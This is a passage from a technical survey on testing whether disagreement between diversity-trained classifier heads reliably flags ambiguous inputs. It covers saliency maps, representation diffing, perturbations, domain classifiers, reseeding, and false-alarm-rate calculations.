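These results cast more doubt on interpreting a single map than on comparing two. Both heads receive the same image with the same edges, so a sharp difference between their maps, as in the DivDis example, must come from the heads. Similar maps are weaker evidence that the heads learned the same thing, because Clark and colleagues found similar maps for networks that had learned different things.

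A map of one image also can't show a feature that is missing from it. In one experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to rely on an artificial patch in its training images, and it often misclassified sheep as cows when the patch was missing. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in these images. Viewers may also judge a map to be bad because it correctly shows a shortcut they didn't expect, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns.

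Looking at many images reduces the risk of choosing a flattering example. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses permutation tests to compare different models' rankings over a whole dataset. However, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that combining maps over a dataset assumes that a shortcut contributes in the same place in every image. This holds for the digit and vehicle images but not for ordinary photographs of cows.

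### Describing the difference

Several recent methods try to show what distinguishes two models instead of where they look. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, look for groups of images that one model treats as similar and the other does not. For each image, they rank all the others by their distance from it in each model's features. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the ranks of the same image in models $A$ and $B$, they compute

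$$\tanh\!\Big(\gamma\,\frac{d_A-d_B}{\min(d_A,d_B)}\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the result levels off. Ranks of 1 and 101 differ by as much as ranks of 500 and 600, but the fraction is $-100$ in the first case and $-0.2$ in the second. The method therefore concentrates on images that at least one model considers close neighbours. It then clusters the results and shows a person small grids of images.

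To test the method on a known difference, researchers took a bird classifier that scores 112 human-defined concepts and removed the score for spotted wings. The grids showed that only the reduced version mixed birds with and without spots. A standard method that explains each model separately produced indistinguishable grids for the two versions, and neither grid was about spots. But when the researchers compared two large models on photographs of maples, only some of the differences they found matched differences in classification.

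This method compares features, so it suits D-BAT's separate networks. DivDis's heads share one set of features, so the method would find no difference between them unless someone first weighted the features by how much each head uses them. An earlier method by the same researchers, *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), shows which visual concepts make two models similar or dissimilar, and it has the same limitation.

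*VERBA* (2025) uses predictions instead. It gives a language model a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and prompts it to describe how their decision boundaries differ, with numerical ranges. This would work for heads with shared features, but its inputs come from tables with a few columns. For photographs, someone would first have to record properties such as the animal, the background and the camera, and the description could mention only those properties.

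For language models, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a *crosscoder*, which learns one dictionary of features for two models and separates out the features that belong to only one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to find subtle differences between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. Two heads on the same frozen model would be even harder to tell apart with a crosscoder.

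### Altering the images

The next check is to blur target images on which the heads disagree, add noise to them or change their style. If a person can still recognise the animal and the background but the heads now agree, their earlier disagreement probably depended on some other feature. Researchers should make the same changes to images on which the heads agreed, to see whether the alteration itself disrupts their predictions.

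*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that predict equally well. In its example, ten models split evenly on whether to accept an applicant. Small, permissible changes to the applicant's data help show whether the models also disagree about similar applicants or only about this one.

Some meaningless disagreements survive such changes. In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels that are each slightly brighter for cows, adding up the pixels gave 97.7% accuracy. Adding noise as large as the pixels' natural variation lowers this only to 92.1%, because most of the noise cancels in the sum. Blurring hardly changes the sum. Subtracting each photograph's average brightness would remove the pattern completely, but someone would have to think of trying it.

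The check can also give a false warning. Blurring removes fine detail, such as a coat's texture or a small sign of disease, and the label may depend on that detail.

### Telling source from target

If a head flips its answers on target data, it must be able to distinguish target data from source data. This suggests training a separate classifier to tell source images from target images, then checking whether its score predicts where the heads disagree. Training this classifier requires no class labels.

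A simple comparison over the whole target set would be misleading, because new combinations of features also reveal that an image is from the target data. Suppose the source data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the target data contain all four combinations equally often. With equal numbers of source and target images, a classifier that sees only the animal and the background would give every cow on sand a 100% probability of being target data. For a cow on grass, the probability would be

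$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.5}=\frac13.$$

An animal head and a background head disagree on exactly the images that score 100%, so the check would give its strongest warning for the pair that diversity training is meant to find.

A better version of this check uses only combinations that occur in both datasets, such as cows on grass. The animal and background heads agree on all of these. A disagreement may be meaningless if a pair of heads agrees on the source images in this group but disagrees on the target images, and the classifier's score predicts which images they disagree on. This check requires knowing the candidate features and having someone sort a sample of target images by animal and background.

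A head can have access to traces that distinguish the two datasets without using them, so being able to separate the datasets is not itself a warning. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained networks to identify which of two image generators had made a picture. A ResNet-50 averaged 99.99% accuracy, while 69 people averaged 62.61%. Linear classifiers on frozen pretrained features also did far better than chance, so freezing an extractor does not necessarily remove these traces.

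*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) found that one vision model's features are enough to predict where its representation disagrees with those of other models. Being predictable doesn't suggest that a disagreement is meaningless, because meaningful disagreements follow a feature of the image and so should be predictable too.

### Training again with new seeds

Repeating the whole training run with new random seeds shows whether the heads divide the target data the same way each time. Comparing the sets of images on which the heads disagree works best, because the heads may swap places between runs.

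The result needs to be compared with the match rate expected by chance. If the heads disagree on a random half of the images in each run, two runs will match on 50% of images, with both pairs disagreeing on 25% and both agreeing on 25%. If the heads disagree on only 10%, two unrelated runs will match on 82%. A match rate close to chance suggests that the disagreements are arbitrary.

A good match is only weak reassurance, because training may find the same nuisance signal every time. The agreement scores measured by Benoit and colleagues don't come from repeating the diversity training, but they show how consistent a poor hypothesis can be. On CIFAR-10, hypotheses found with a plain network and a vision transformer scored between 0.85 and 0.90, higher than the true labelling (0.80 and 0.76), yet they classified only 56% to 59% of test images correctly.

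A poor match can be misleading too. With four predictive features and two heads, there are six possible pairs of features, so different runs could find different pairs, all of them meaningful.

### Test sets in which one known feature varies

On the collages, testing every head on each single-tile test set gives a table of accuracies with one row per head. Teney and colleagues looked for a diagonal pattern in this table, with each selected model doing well on one tile and near chance on the others. If two heads have nearly identical rows, they may be using the same feature. A head that is accurate on source data but at chance on every single-tile set must be using something other than the tested features.

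For numerical inputs, correlations can replace separate test sets. Lee and colleagues generated points with three coordinates and measured how strongly each head's output correlated with each coordinate. Independently trained networks used a roughly equal mix of the three, while DivDis's heads relied more on individual ones.

Real data rarely separate so neatly. For the chest X-rays, Lee and colleagues compared patients with and without a drain. An ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.904 for patients with a drain and 0.717 for those without. The chosen DivDis head had AUCs of 0.902 and 0.737. The small gain for patients without a drain suggests that this head relies slightly more on the lung, but it still performs much worse for them than for patients with a drain.

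This is the most direct check for features that people have thought of, but it can't identify any others. It requires labels or constructed images for each feature, and pasted or generated images may contain artefacts that affect the heads.

### Why one accurate head is not enough

Most published results are for the best head under oracle selection. Benoit and colleagues justify this by pointing out that no selection method can help if none of the heads is good. This measure is right for someone who wants one accurate classifier, but it is a maximum, so it gives no information about the other heads.

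For example, one head might recognise the animal perfectly, while the other predicts from the background but reverses its answer on a random half of the target photographs. If the target data contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often, both of DivDis's target terms are zero and oracle accuracy is 100%.

The heads disagree on half of the photographs in which the animal and background conflict and on half of those in which they match, so their disagreement doesn't indicate which photographs are ambiguous. Someone who labelled a few of the ambiguous photographs could still select the head that relies on the animal, but couldn't use disagreement between the heads to find more of them.

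The best head's accuracy also tends to rise with the number of heads. If 64 heads guess at random on 100 labelled images, the best will get about 62% right on average. Testing that head on new images would reveal this, but it wouldn't show what the other heads had learned.

### Data with only one plausible reading

The check that takes the most work is to train with the same diversity objective on data whose label has only one plausible reading. For cows and camels, the source data could show both animals on both backgrounds, so that the background no longer fits the labels. If the heads still disagree on many target images, disagreement is poor evidence that a label is ambiguous.

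Lee and colleagues came close to this when they gradually removed the correlation between digits and vehicles from the source data. They plotted accuracy, which became similar to other methods' accuracy, but this doesn't show how often the heads still disagreed.

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) use a related control to detect changes in the data. They train classifiers to agree with an existing model on its training data and contradict it on $m$ new inputs. Each contradiction has a weight of $1/(m+1)$, so contradicting the model on every new input is worth less than one more agreement on the training data. They train a second group of classifiers to contradict the model on unseen data from the original distribution. Disagreement on the new inputs counts as evidence of a harmful change only if it exceeds the second group's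 disagreement.

The same baseline would be useful for diverse heads. On a new photograph of a cow on grass from the original source, classifying by animal and classifying by background both give "cow", so any disagreement between heads is a false alarm. But these photographs lack the trace left by the target cameras, so this baseline would miss heads that flip their answers on target data. The baseline should therefore also include unambiguous images from the target cameras.

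Agreement between people can help identify unambiguous cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) calls a text clear if two people give it the same label and ambiguous if they don't. In the more reliable studies, 13 language models agreed with a third person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the ambiguous texts. But people who share an assumption may agree on a case that has another plausible reading.

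The false-alarm rate matters because unambiguous cases are usually more common. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases are ambiguous and that the heads disagree on 90% of these, which gives 180 correct alarms. The usefulness of an alarm then depends on how often the heads disagree on the other 800:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance of ambiguity after an alarm | Chance of ambiguity without an alarm |
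|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 640 | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 400 | 31% | 5% |
| 10% | 80 | 69% | 3% |

With a false-alarm rate of 80%, the chance of ambiguity after an alarm is $180/(180+640)\approx22\%$, barely more than the 20% chance before checking the heads. With a rate of 10%, it is $180/(180+80)\approx69\%$. The alarm catches 90% of ambiguous cases either way, so that figure alone is a poor measure of its value. Even the better alarm is weak when ambiguity is rare. If only 2% of cases were ambiguous, the chance of ambiguity after an alarm would be 16%, even with a 10% false-alarm rate.

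A small control set leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. Five false alarms in 50 unambiguous cases give an estimate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. If we still assume that 20% of cases are ambiguous, the chance that a case raising an alarm is ambiguous ranges from 51% to 87% across that interval.

High false-alarm rates also occur in practice. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) used differences in several agents' reasoning to predict which cases people would disagree about. Flagging cases by the size of these differences alone caught most of the cases that divided people but also flagged many in which the agents merely reasoned differently. Also checking whether the agents reached the same conclusion balanced missed cases and false alarms better.
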